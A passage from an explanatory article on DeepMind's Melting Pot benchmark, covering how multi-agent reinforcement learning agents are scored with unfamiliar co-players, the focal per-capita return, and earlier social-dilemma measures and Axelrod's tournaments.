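# Melting Pot's test of agents with co-players they never trained with

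## Why a trained agent's score depends on who it plays with

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-player computer games for testing groups of artificial agents. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it in July 2021, and Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Developers may train their agents on a game for as long as they like, but the agents are scored in matches where pre-trained bots they have never encountered usually fill some of the places. The first release had 21 games, called substrates, and about 85 scenarios, most of which combine a game with a particular set of bots. These original games take between two and sixteen players, and most take about eight. Version 2.0, which Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has over 50 substrates and over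 250 scenarios.

### Learning from reward, alone and in company

The agents in these games are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to make rewarding behaviour more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on what the agent has observed and done so far. An episode is one run of a game from start to finish, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. Nobody gives the agents the rules. In Melting Pot, they see a small window of coloured pixels around themselves and have to find out by trial which actions earn rewards.

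In *Commons Harvest*, one of the original games, an agent earns one point for each apple it eats. Eaten apples grow back only if other apples remain close by, and they grow back faster when there are more of them, so a patch that loses its last apple stays empty for the rest of the episode. An agent that leaves the last few apples alone will eat steadily if its neighbours do the same. With one greedy neighbour, an agent following the same policy on the same map may lose the patch and stop earning points.

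A single agent's expected return in a fixed world depends only on its policy and the game. When there are several agents, each one's expected return also depends on the other agents' policies. For any one agent, the others are part of the environment, so a change in their behaviour changes the task.

### Self-play and private habits

The easiest training partners to obtain are copies of the agent itself. In self-play, an agent practises against itself, or a group of agents learns together from scratch. This has worked very well for Go, and *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains why. If self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the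 best possible worst case, so no opponent can exploit it, familiar or not.

A trained agent can score worse with new partners when players need to match one another's choices and more than one choice would work. Driving is the standard example, since it works if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if drivers mix the two. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with groups of ten agents that moved around a grid, seeing only their surroundings. Each agent earned 1 point for every destination it reached and lost 5 for every collision with another agent. They trained 20 such groups separately. Some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right, and each did well among its own members. An agent that joined nine drivers from a group with the opposite habit earned less, although it was as competent as before.

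The newcomer was missing only a little information. When Lerer and Peysakhovich added twenty observations of the host group to an agent's training, two for each driver, the agent learned to drive on the group's side of the road. Twenty observations were far too few to learn driving by imitation alone.

Machine-learning researchers call it overfitting when a system learns details of its training material that don't hold elsewhere. Here the training material is the other players. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the seed of the random number generator, and then paired player one from one run with player two from another. If D is the average return of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs that did not, the proportional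 loss is (D − O) / D. In laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34%. On the worst of three maps, the loss was 72%.

But the same procedure found almost no effect in two other games. Swapping partners lowered the return by 0.3% in a game of collecting apples and by about 2% in one where both agents had to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suppose that these games required no coordination, which seems right. How much an agent's score depends on its partners depends partly on the game, so testing an agent with strangers will reveal little if players can safely ignore each other.

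Researchers now usually call the two averages the self-play score and the cross-play score. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) treats a large gap between them as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions, and describes such conventions as still typical of off-the-shelf training methods. Training on many maps doesn't remove the problem either. In a task from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two agents earn a reward only by standing on the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with the goals in many positions coped well with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied population of partners.

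### When the players want different things

Drivers choosing a side of the road all want the same outcome. In most Melting Pot scenarios the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, which makes them mixed-motive games. Among these the best-known kind is the social dilemma, a situation in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is its simplest form. Melting Pot's version has these payoffs for a single encounter:

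| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

You earn one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But two defectors earn 1 point each, while two cooperators earn 3 each. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues noted in *Melting Pot* (2021), DeepMind's announcement of the suite, that traffic can have this structure too. Every car has a reason to get its passenger to their destination as fast as possible, but when all the cars press ahead, the road clogs up for everyone.

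Social dilemmas make self-play scores misleading in a way that the driving game does not. If one group of agents always cooperates and another always defects, the cooperators get 3 per encounter among themselves and the defectors get 1, so self-play return puts the cooperators far ahead. But when one member of each group plays strangers who always defect, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 1. With strangers who always cooperate, they get 3 and 4, so the defector scores higher in both cases. The cooperator can come out ahead again if the strangers meet the same agent repeatedly and answer defection with defection, because the defector then gets 4 once and 1 in every later encounter. A test with unfamiliar players therefore needs to specify which ones, since the ranking depends on them.

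### Borrowing the held-out test

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from labelled examples. A program that has memorised a thousand labelled photographs will label those thousand perfectly but may be useless on the next one, so researchers have long kept some photographs out of training and scored the program on those. Leibo and colleagues wanted the same kind of test for agents that learn in groups, a field that had no broadly accepted test set in 2021. Agapiou and colleagues later warned that without such a test, researchers may mistake agents becoming "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior" for progress.

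A good test set for agents is hard to build because it needs dozens of environments, and Leibo and colleagues estimate that each one takes about as much engineering as a new computer game. A new test item for an image classifier needs only a photograph and a label.

Melting Pot creates new tests by keeping the game and changing the players. It treats the other players as part of each agent's environment, so putting new players in an old game makes a new test. Reinforcement learning can also train these players, which saves much of the human labour. Melting Pot gets about 85 test scenarios from 21 games this way.

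DeepMind's announcement separates physical variation, such as weather and lighting, from social variation, meaning changes in how others behave. Melting Pot deliberately tests only social variation. An agent can do well on one kind without having been tested on the other. For example, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained simulated drivers that reached their goals 99.8% of the time across 10,000 held-out traffic scenes. That is an excellent result on new scenes, but it doesn't show how well those drivers would do among others with different habits.

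The analogy with supervised learning is also loose because held-out photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, whereas Melting Pot's bots come from a designer's idea of an interesting co-player. Nothing ensures that agents practising among themselves will have encountered anything similar. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that, to do well, a population must have adequately explored behaviour like that of the bots during self-play. A poor score may therefore mean that the agents learned brittle habits, or that they never had the chance to learn the right ones.

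### The self-driving fleet

To explain what a good score ought to stand for, Leibo and colleagues describe a manufacturer of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or so popular that they soon become the majority. The share could even change overnight, if a competitor recalled its cars or the law banned human driving. The company's fleet, and any car or group of cars from it, has to meet three requirements:

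1. It must perform well across a range of social situations in which individuals depend on one another.
2. It must interact effectively with unfamiliar individuals, possibly human, whom it never saw in training.
3. It must pass a universalization test, which means giving a satisfactory answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

The example was hypothetical in 2021, but by 2026 several groups were training driving policies by self-play, and the need to cope with unfamiliar individuals had become a practical concern. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and then staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road behind a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way, and hiding the stop line changed the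 outcome only once. That arrangement works among copies of the same policy, but a human on the side road would be waiting for the other car to pass. In a different simulator, with a different kind of traffic, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and braked. The other car braked too, and neither did anything to clear the road. Sisask and colleagues count heavy reliance on other vehicles' cooperation among the policy's failures, but they had also given it no reward for yielding at stop lines, so unfamiliar traffic isn't the whole explanation.

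In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the traffic around a driver trained by self-play. On a set of difficult scenes, it scored 59 out of 100 among cars trained in the same way and between 37 and 47 in seven other kinds of traffic. They conclude that such drivers overfit to their training opponents, but their table gives some reason for caution. In the standard rule-based traffic, the self-play driver scored 45, about a quarter less than among the self-play cars. A simple rule-based driver, which had no training partners to overfit to, fell by about the same proportion, from 21 to 15. Much of the self-play driver's drop in that traffic may therefore be because the self-play cars were easier to drive among. Any test that swaps the co-players, including Melting Pot, is ambiguous in the same way, because the new co-players may be harder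 to play with as well as unfamiliar.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used self-play but penalised their policy for straying far from one that had learned from records of human driving. When they paired cars from five separate training runs, they found no systematic loss. Switching to partners from another run changed the success rate by about half a percentage point at most, and at one late stage of training the rate was 93.9% with either kind of partner. Shared human habits seem to have kept the runs from diverging. Success did fall when the surrounding cars replayed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of shared conventions, but replayed cars also can't respond to other cars. Partners trained the same way in another run are still fairly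 similar, so the result doesn't show how the policy would do with less familiar partners. Melting Pot's bots, which its designers train separately and often for some specific behaviour, are meant to differ more from the agents they meet.

Unlike the other requirements, universalization involves no strangers. The tester fills every place in the game with copies of a single policy, which exposes populations whose members have specialised and can't manage without one another. Leibo and colleagues concede that developers could build this check into training, and that it would then no longer measure generalization, but they kept it to diagnose failures. The aims listed on Google DeepMind's project page for the suite now include the range of social situations and the unfamiliar individuals, but not universalization.

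## How the protocol separates the game from the players and computes a score

Leibo and colleagues summarize their method with the informal equation "substrate + background population = scenario." The substrate is the game without its players, and the background population is the set of bots pre-trained for that game. A scenario fills some of the player slots with some of these bots and the rest with the focal population, the agents being tested.

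### A test from start to finish

*Clean Up*, one of the original games, has seven players, who earn one point for each apple they pick in an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a steady rate. Apples grow more slowly as pollution rises, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it and earn no points for cleaning.

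To enter agents for this game, a developer first trains a group of them on it. Agapiou and colleagues say "anything goes" at this stage, as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios. For example, a developer may let the agents see one another's observations and rewards during training, or give them extra rewards for useful intermediate steps. In the test, each agent sees only its own small window and collects only the game's ordinary rewards, so an agent that depends on such help will do badly.

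In their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained a new group of agents for each of the 21 games, because observations and actions can differ between games and a policy for one game can't simply play another. Each group had as many agents as the game had players. All of them played in every episode, and each trained for a billion steps. Melting Pot therefore compares training methods by how well the populations they produce perform.

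When training ends, the developer freezes the population, so the agents no longer learn. A frozen agent can still respond to the other players, because its policy depends on everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. It might start by cleaning the river, then stop if nobody else helps. But it begins every episode with the same policy, whatever happened in earlier ones.

In one *Clean Up* scenario, four places are for focal players and three are for bots that eat apples and never clean. The tester fills each focal place by drawing an agent at random from the focal population, independently of the other draws, so the same agent can occupy two places in one episode. The tester draws the bots from the background population in the same way. The bots don't learn either, and to the focal players they are part of the surroundings, like the river. Leibo and colleagues formally define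 a scenario as the smaller game, here for four players, that remains once the bots are in place.

The seven then play an episode. The tester adds up each focal player's reward, averages the four totals and ignores the bots' rewards. Repeating this over many episodes, with fresh draws each time, gives an estimate of the population's expected score in that scenario.

### The formula

This score is the focal per-capita return. For a focal population f in a given scenario, it is

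$$\bar{R}(f \mid M, c, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{c_1 R_1(\pi \mid M) + \dots + c_N R_N(\pi \mid M)}{m} \right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $M$ | the substrate |
| $N$ | the number of places in the game |
| $m$ | the number of places that focal players fill |
| $f$ | the focal population, as a probability distribution over policies |
| $g$ | the background population, as a probability distribution over the bots' policies |
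| $c$ | the configuration, a list of ones and zeros in which $c_i$ is 1 if place $i$ is for a focal player and 0 if it is for a bot |
| $h_i$ | the population from which the tester draws the player for place $i$: $f$ if $c_i$ is 1, $g$ if $c_i$ is 0 |
| $\pi$ | the list of all the players' policies, with $\pi_i$ for the player in place $i$ |
| $R_i(\pi \mid M)$ | the total reward that the player in place $i$ can expect in an episode, given everyone's policies |
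| $\mathbb{E}$ | the average over all the ways the draws from $h_1$ to $h_N$ could turn out |

In the *Clean Up* scenario, N is 7, m is 4 and c is (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying by $c_i$ removes the bots' returns from the sum, and dividing by m instead of N gives the mean return per focal player. If there are no bots, every $c_i$ is 1 and the formula gives the population's mean return when its members play only with each other.

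A mean does not reflect how the focal players divide their rewards. In *Commons Harvest: Closed*, apples grow in rooms that a single player can guard, and agents do well by seizing a room and keeping the others out. Agapiou and colleagues point out that agents could in principle take turns and collect just as much with less inequality, but this would not raise their score.

Agapiou and colleagues left the bots' rewards out of the score because they wanted one clear measure for the whole suite. Some Melting Pot games are zero-sum, so whatever one side wins the other loses. They note that the total reward of everyone in these games is always zero, so it can't distinguish a good population from a bad one. This is a good reason not to use the total everywhere, but it doesn't show that the focal players' reward is the right measure in a social dilemma, where the total varies and focal players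 can gain at the bots' expense. Agapiou and colleagues propose the bots' reward as a secondary measure for such cases.

### Residents, visitors and copies

A scenario is in resident mode if focal players outnumber bots and in visitor mode if bots outnumber focal players. The *Clean Up* scenario with three apple-eating bots is in resident mode. Its four focal players have to do all the cleaning and still get back to the orchard before the bots have eaten everything. In a visitor-mode scenario for the same game, three focal players join four bots that spend most of their time cleaning and rarely eat, so the focal players should pick apples instead of cleaning the river. A population that always cleans or never cleans will therefore do poorly in one of the two scenarios.

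Visitor mode often tests whether an agent can recognise a local convention and follow it. In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, players collect tokens of three colours and earn a reward when they meet someone who has collected the same colour. The first release had three scenarios in which one focal player joined seven bots that all preferred the same colour, and that colour was different in each scenario. An agent that had settled on a favourite colour in training could do well in only one of the three.

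Resident mode is a milder test of dealing with strangers, because most of a focal player's co-players come from its own population. *Commons Harvest: Partnership* has a room with two entrances, which two players must guard together. In one resident-mode scenario, both players who start inside are focal, and Agapiou and colleagues remark that cooperating with familiar partners is enough to do well. In a visitor-mode scenario with the same bots, the only focal player must guard the room with a stranger. Other scenarios in the first release have equal numbers of focal players and bots. In *Capture the Flag*, four focal players may face a team of four bots.

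The developer doesn't know in advance how many focal players there will be. In *Melting Pot Contest*, a report on a competition that used the suite, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) explain that the number matters because one agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do no harm in a large group, but it can be disastrous if many agents do the same at once. A population therefore needs to score well in both modes.

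In universalization mode, copies of one randomly drawn focal agent fill every place. This differs from self-play, where the agents that trained together may each have learned a different job. In one chemistry game, players need to keep two cycles of reactions running. Leibo and colleagues found that one kind of agent did well there in self-play and in the scenarios with bots, but scored poorly in universalization mode because some agents had specialised and relied on the others to behave in a particular way.

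Copies can also make a game easier. Players of *Allelopathic Harvest* earn more from berries of their favourite colour, so players with different favourites disagree about which colour to plant. Copies of one agent all have the same favourite, which removes the conflict. A high universalization score is therefore not evidence that the agents could have resolved it.

Agapiou and colleagues list no universalization tests among the scenarios of version 2.0. According to the project's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, that version replaced all the earlier substrates, bots and scenarios. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones, even for games that kept their names.

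### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

Suppose a developer trains seven agents together on *Clean Up*, and two learn always to clean while the other five learn always to eat. This is efficient because two cleaners at a time produce the best rate of apple growth. All seven agents play in every training episode, so each episode has exactly two cleaners.

Independent sampling usually doesn't preserve the arrangement of two cleaners and five eaters. In the scenario with four focal players and three bots that never clean, each focal place has a 5 in 7 chance of going to an eater. All four places go to eaters with probability (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and nobody cleans the river in those episodes. Even if the tester filled all seven places from this population, there would be exactly two cleaners only about 32% of the time. In universalization mode there would never be exactly two. Five draws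 out of seven would give a group of eaters waiting for apples that don't grow, and the other two would give a group where everyone cleans and nobody eats.

Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they want a population of generalists, as in their example of the self-driving fleet. Agents can still divide the work during the episode, each taking up whatever job the others have left undone. Redundancy can also protect a population, for instance if many of its agents are willing to clean.

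The penalty makes sense if nobody can control which agents will end up together, but it is harder to justify for a team whose members will always work with each other. Such a team could safely rely on its two cleaners, but it would still score low in Melting Pot.

### Roles in version 2.0

The first release fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same kinds of observations and the same actions. Version 2.0 added roles, which are assigned to places in the game and determine what the player in each place can see and do.

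*Daycare*, for example, has one parent and one child. The parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. The child can reach only the shrubs and eat only one kind of fruit, and the parent can't tell which kind. If the child goes too long without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for a while, and the parent earns nothing from eating until it returns. The parent has to learn to look after the child, and the child has to learn to show what it wants. A focal agent may play either part. As the child, it meets a helpful parent in one scenario and a parent who ignores it in another.

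Developers now train policies for each role, and the tester fills each place with an agent that can play that role. In the formula, f and g become distributions that depend on the role. The test therefore doesn't penalize a division of labour that follows the roles. If some agents have learned only to be predators and others only to be prey, the tester will never put a predator in a prey's place.

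The tester can also vary the roles. Agapiou and colleagues define a scenario by the game, the list of roles, the number of focal players and the bots, and developers know only the game during training. In the version of *Allelopathic Harvest* that agents normally train on, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. One test scenario puts four focal players who all prefer red among twelve bots that plant green. These focal players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green one, but berries ripen faster when more of the field is the same colour. Four players are too few to turn the field red, so they do better to accept green.

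### A worked example

A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows how the score can differ from self-play return. There are eight players, and each pair plays ten rounds. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. These are the payoffs in version 2.0. In the first release, a lone defector got 4. All scores below are means per round.

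Consider three focal populations, each made up of identical agents:

- Population A always cooperates.
- Population B always defects.
- Population G cooperates with each partner until that partner defects, and from then on defects against that partner.

In self-play, A and G both score 3 and B scores 1. Universalization mode gives the same scores, since all members of a population are already alike. Neither test can distinguish A from G, because agents from G behave exactly like agents from A until they meet a defector.

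In a game with six focal players and two bots that always defect, each focal player has five partners from its own population and the two bots. An agent from A gets 3 from each of the five and nothing from the bots, so it averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 0) / 7 = 2.14. An agent from B gets 1 from everybody. An agent from G gets 0 from each bot in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 0.9 per round, so it averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 0.9) / 7 = 2.40.

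In the next scenario, two focal players join six bots that always cooperate. Agents from A and G score 3. An agent from B scores 1 against its fellow defector and 5 against each bot, for an average of (1 + 6 × 5) / 7 = 4.43.

Finally, two focal players join six bots that play like G. Members of A and G again score 3. An agent from B gets 5 from each bot in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining nine, or 1.4 per round. Its average over its seven co-players is (1 + 6 × 1.4) / 7 = 1.34.

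| | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Six focal players, two defecting bots | 2.14 | 1 | 2.40 |
| Two focal players, six unconditional cooperators | 3 | 4.43 | 3 |
| Two focal players, six bots that play like G | 3 | 1.34 | 3 |
| Mean of the three scenarios | 2.71 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Mean without the last scenario | 2.57 | 2.71 | 2.70 |

Averaged over all three scenarios, G ranks first and A second, a difference that self-play could not show. It comes entirely from the scenario with defecting bots, where G leads by 0.26 points, so a suite without such bots would not have shown it either. A and G tie in the other two scenarios, which reduces the average gap to 0.09.

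B gets the highest figure in the table by exploiting bots that never fight back. Each of those bots averages 2.14 alongside two defectors, compared with 3 alongside A or G, but the score doesn't include that loss. The real suite has a very similar scenario, and Leibo and colleagues state that a rational visitor's objective there is to exploit the cooperators. A high focal per-capita return therefore doesn't always indicate cooperation.

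Missing this opportunity is not a flaw in G, because unconditional cooperators and bots that play like G behave identically until somebody defects. An agent can find out which it is facing only by risking a defection. Agapiou and colleagues make the same point about their own prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that probes a partner for weakness can lose that partner's cooperation for the rest of the episode. They recommend cooperating first and retaliating if necessary, although plain defection would earn more against some of the bots.

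In this example, agents can beat G by playing like G for nine rounds and then always defecting in the tenth, when retaliation is no longer possible. They average only 2.8 in self-play, less than A or G, but 2.85 over the three scenarios, more than either. The original Melting Pot had a similar weakness. Its episodes of the prisoner's dilemma always lasted 1,000 steps, and Leibo and colleagues thought that the best strategy against retaliating bots was probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect. In version 2.0, an episode of this game lasts at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10% chance of stopping after each further 100.

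In the real game, unlike the example, players also walk around collecting tokens that stand for cooperation or defection, and they choose whom to engage, so good agents could avoid the two defectors and deal mostly with one another. The retaliating bots are also cruder than G. After enough defections against them, they defect against everyone, and soon all the bots are defecting.

The last row of the table shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of scenarios. Without the bots that play like G, population B moves from last place to first, about a hundredth of a point ahead of G, although no agent has changed its behaviour. Dropping a scenario is the same as giving it zero weight, and less extreme changes in weight can also put B ahead of G. If all three scenarios are kept, this happens once the unconditional cooperators count for slightly more than half of the total and the other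 two scenarios share the rest equally.

The ranking also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 4 points, as in the first release, B would average 2.29 without the last scenario and would still come last. Plain averages are reasonable here because every scenario uses the same payoffs. Testers who combine different games first rescale the returns, as *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes for the competition. They must still decide which scenarios to include and how much each should count, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking of agents depends on what each scenario contributes to the overall score.

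## What earlier measures of social dilemmas recorded

Melting Pot drew on two earlier lines of research. In one, DeepMind researchers measured either the incentives in a game or how well a group did on its own. Joel Leibo, the first author of the 2021 Melting Pot paper, co-wrote three papers that used these measures. The other line of research began with computer tournaments around 1980 and scored strategies by how well they did with unfamiliar co-players.

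### Payoff matrices from trained policies

In a textbook prisoner's dilemma, each player picks one of two moves, "cooperate" or "defect". A game in which agents walk around picking apples has no such labels, so it isn't obvious whether it is a social dilemma at all. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, proposed finding out by experiment. They start from four payoffs:

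- R is what each player gets if both cooperate.
- P is what each player gets if both defect.
- T is what a defector gets when the other player cooperates.
- S is what that cooperator gets.

A two-player game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of a defecting partner (P > S), or both. The condition 2R > T + S means that a pair does better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

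One of their games is *Gathering*, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. A player hit twice leaves the game for a while, and the other has the apples to itself. Firing earns nothing directly. Agents learned to fire more often when apples grew back more slowly or hits removed players for longer. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues therefore used agents trained in settings with little firing as cooperators and agents trained in settings with frequent firing as defectors. They paired these agents in every combination and averaged the rewards over many episodes until the four payoffs stopped changing. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were prisoner's dilemmas.

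The method works only if the researcher can sort policies into cooperators and defectors beforehand. Aggressiveness is a matter of degree, so the researcher has to choose cut-offs, and policies that fall between them count as neither.

The matrix also doesn't show how hard each behaviour is to learn. In *Wolfpack*, the other game in the paper, two wolves earn more if both are nearby when one catches the prey. Both games produced prisoner's dilemmas at some settings, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in *Gathering* and more cooperative in *Wolfpack*. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues explain that the difficult skill is aiming at a rival in *Gathering* and hunting together in *Wolfpack*.

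The cooperators and defectors had trained under different conditions, so they had never played together before they were matched. This is close to Melting Pot's method, but in 2017 the researchers used the matches to classify the game and did not score agents on how well they coped with unfamiliar co-players.

### Four measures of how a group fares

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied larger groups in an apple-picking game that later became *Commons Harvest*. Players could tag one another with a beam, and a tagged player was out of the game for 25 steps. They argued that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have mixed incentives, and proposed four. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where $R^i$ is the total reward of agent i, these are:

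$$\text{Efficiency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}\right]$$

$$\text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left|R^i - R^j\right|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right]$$

$$\text{Peace} = N - \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[d^1 + \dots + d^N\right]$$

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. In a group of N agents, equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything.

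In the sustainability formula, $t^i$ is the average time at which agent i collects its rewards. If agents pick apples at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is about 500. If they pick at a steady rate until the apples run out halfway through, it is about 250. In the peace formula, $d^i$ is the number of steps that agent i spends in time-out, so peace is the average number of agents in play.

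The four measures moved in different directions as the agents learned. At first the agents wandered at random and found plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes of training, they harvested so well that they stripped the orchard partway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. The agents had learned to tag one another, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. Efficiency alone would not have shown that tagging caused the recovery.

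Perolat and colleagues found that rewards were less equal on maps where an area had only one entrance than on maps with several entrances or no walls. An agent could learn to keep the others out of an area with one entrance and take most of the rewards.

These measures are more practical than the payoff matrix because they can be calculated from a record of what happened, without anyone having to label policies as cooperative. But the agents in the record had all trained together, so the measures describe how such a group affects its own members and its orchard. They don't show how any member would do in a group it hadn't trained with.

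This gap mattered in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained agents with a penalty for earning more than others, which they describe as a simple model of guilt. In *Cleanup*, the forerunner of *Clean Up*, groups of five such agents reached a high collective return, with two of them consistently doing most of the cleaning. But the group's own return could not have revealed that cooperation required every agent in the group to have the penalty, which is why Hughes and colleagues call these agents "quite exploitable".

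### Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Five players with two choices each produce 32 combinations. Hughes and colleagues instead used a Schelling diagram, as Perolat and colleagues had done the year before. The diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, treats all cooperators as interchangeable and all defectors likewise, so only the number of each matters.

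Let $R_c(k)$ be the average payoff to cooperators when k players cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ the average payoff to defectors. For each possible number ℓ of cooperators among the other players, the diagram shows the remaining player's payoff for cooperating, $R_c(\ell+1)$, and for defecting, $R_d(\ell)$. The game is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, each player gets a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when that player cooperates alone. Second, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

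To draw the curves, Hughes and colleagues changed the games so that agents were certain to cooperate or defect. In the apple-picking game, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In *Cleanup*, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage cooperation. The diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas.

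Perolat and colleagues compared policies that tag with policies that don't. Late in training, tagging earned a player a higher return whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group's average return was highest when seven players did not tag. Like the payoff matrix, this comparison measures incentives. It shows which of two policies gets a higher return in a particular mixture of players, and someone has to choose the two policies first.

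### The worked example under these measures

In the worked example of the previous section, population A always cooperates, B always defects, and G cooperates with each partner until that partner defects. Suppose each population plays only among its own eight members. Counting a player's reward in each round as its average over its seven co-players, the measures of Perolat and colleagues come out as follows:

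| | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (group total per round) | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainability (average round, out of 10) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Peace (players in the game) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only efficiency distinguishes B from the others, and no measure distinguishes A from G. A and G behave identically in self-play, so any measure calculated from self-play, including a new one, must give them the same value.

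The payoff matrix can distinguish them because it includes games against defectors. With A as the cooperators and B as the defectors, the payoffs are R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With G as the cooperators, R and P stay the same, but T falls to 1.4 and S rises to 0.9, because G retaliates from the second round onwards. Greed is no longer a reason to defect, because T is now less than R. Fear is still a slight reason, because P exceeds S by 0.1. This pattern of payoffs is called a stag hunt.

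The rules are the same in both cases, so the change from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt comes entirely from the cooperators. The 2017 method detects the difference between A and G but records it as a difference between two games. Scoring the agents requires fixing the defectors and comparing how A and G do against them, as Melting Pot does.

### Tournaments among strangers

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had scored strategies in roughly this way decades earlier. His *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reported a tournament of computer programs, most of them written by experts in game theory. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, won by scoring the most points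 in total. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full results.

The eight "nice" entries, which were never the first to defect, took the top eight places. Two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each over 200 rounds. Each of the eight scored 596 or 600 against its own copy, but their averages over all 15 pairings ranged from 472 to 504. Self-play therefore showed almost none of the differences that appeared against other people's programs, as in the worked example.

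The ranking also depended heavily on which other programs had entered. According to Rapoport and colleagues, two of the other programs largely determined the order of the eight nice ones. When they counted only the matches among those eight, tit-for-tat tied for last place. They also tried a format in which the winners of three groups of five programs met in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, and the program that had originally come second won 30%.

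Axelrod's second tournament had 63 programs, including one that played at random, and tit-for-tat won again. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reproduced this result. They also added new strategies and found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, which was hard to beat while the original entries made up most of the field.

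Axelrod's score is very close to a focal per-capita return with one focal player. It is the entrant's average points against a set of strangers, and the strangers' own points don't affect it. The entrant's match against a copy of itself also resembles universalization mode in a two-player game. But the strangers were the other contestants' programs, so the test changed with every new set of entries. A researcher with a new strategy a year later could run the same test only if someone had preserved the programs.

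### Partners who share a goal

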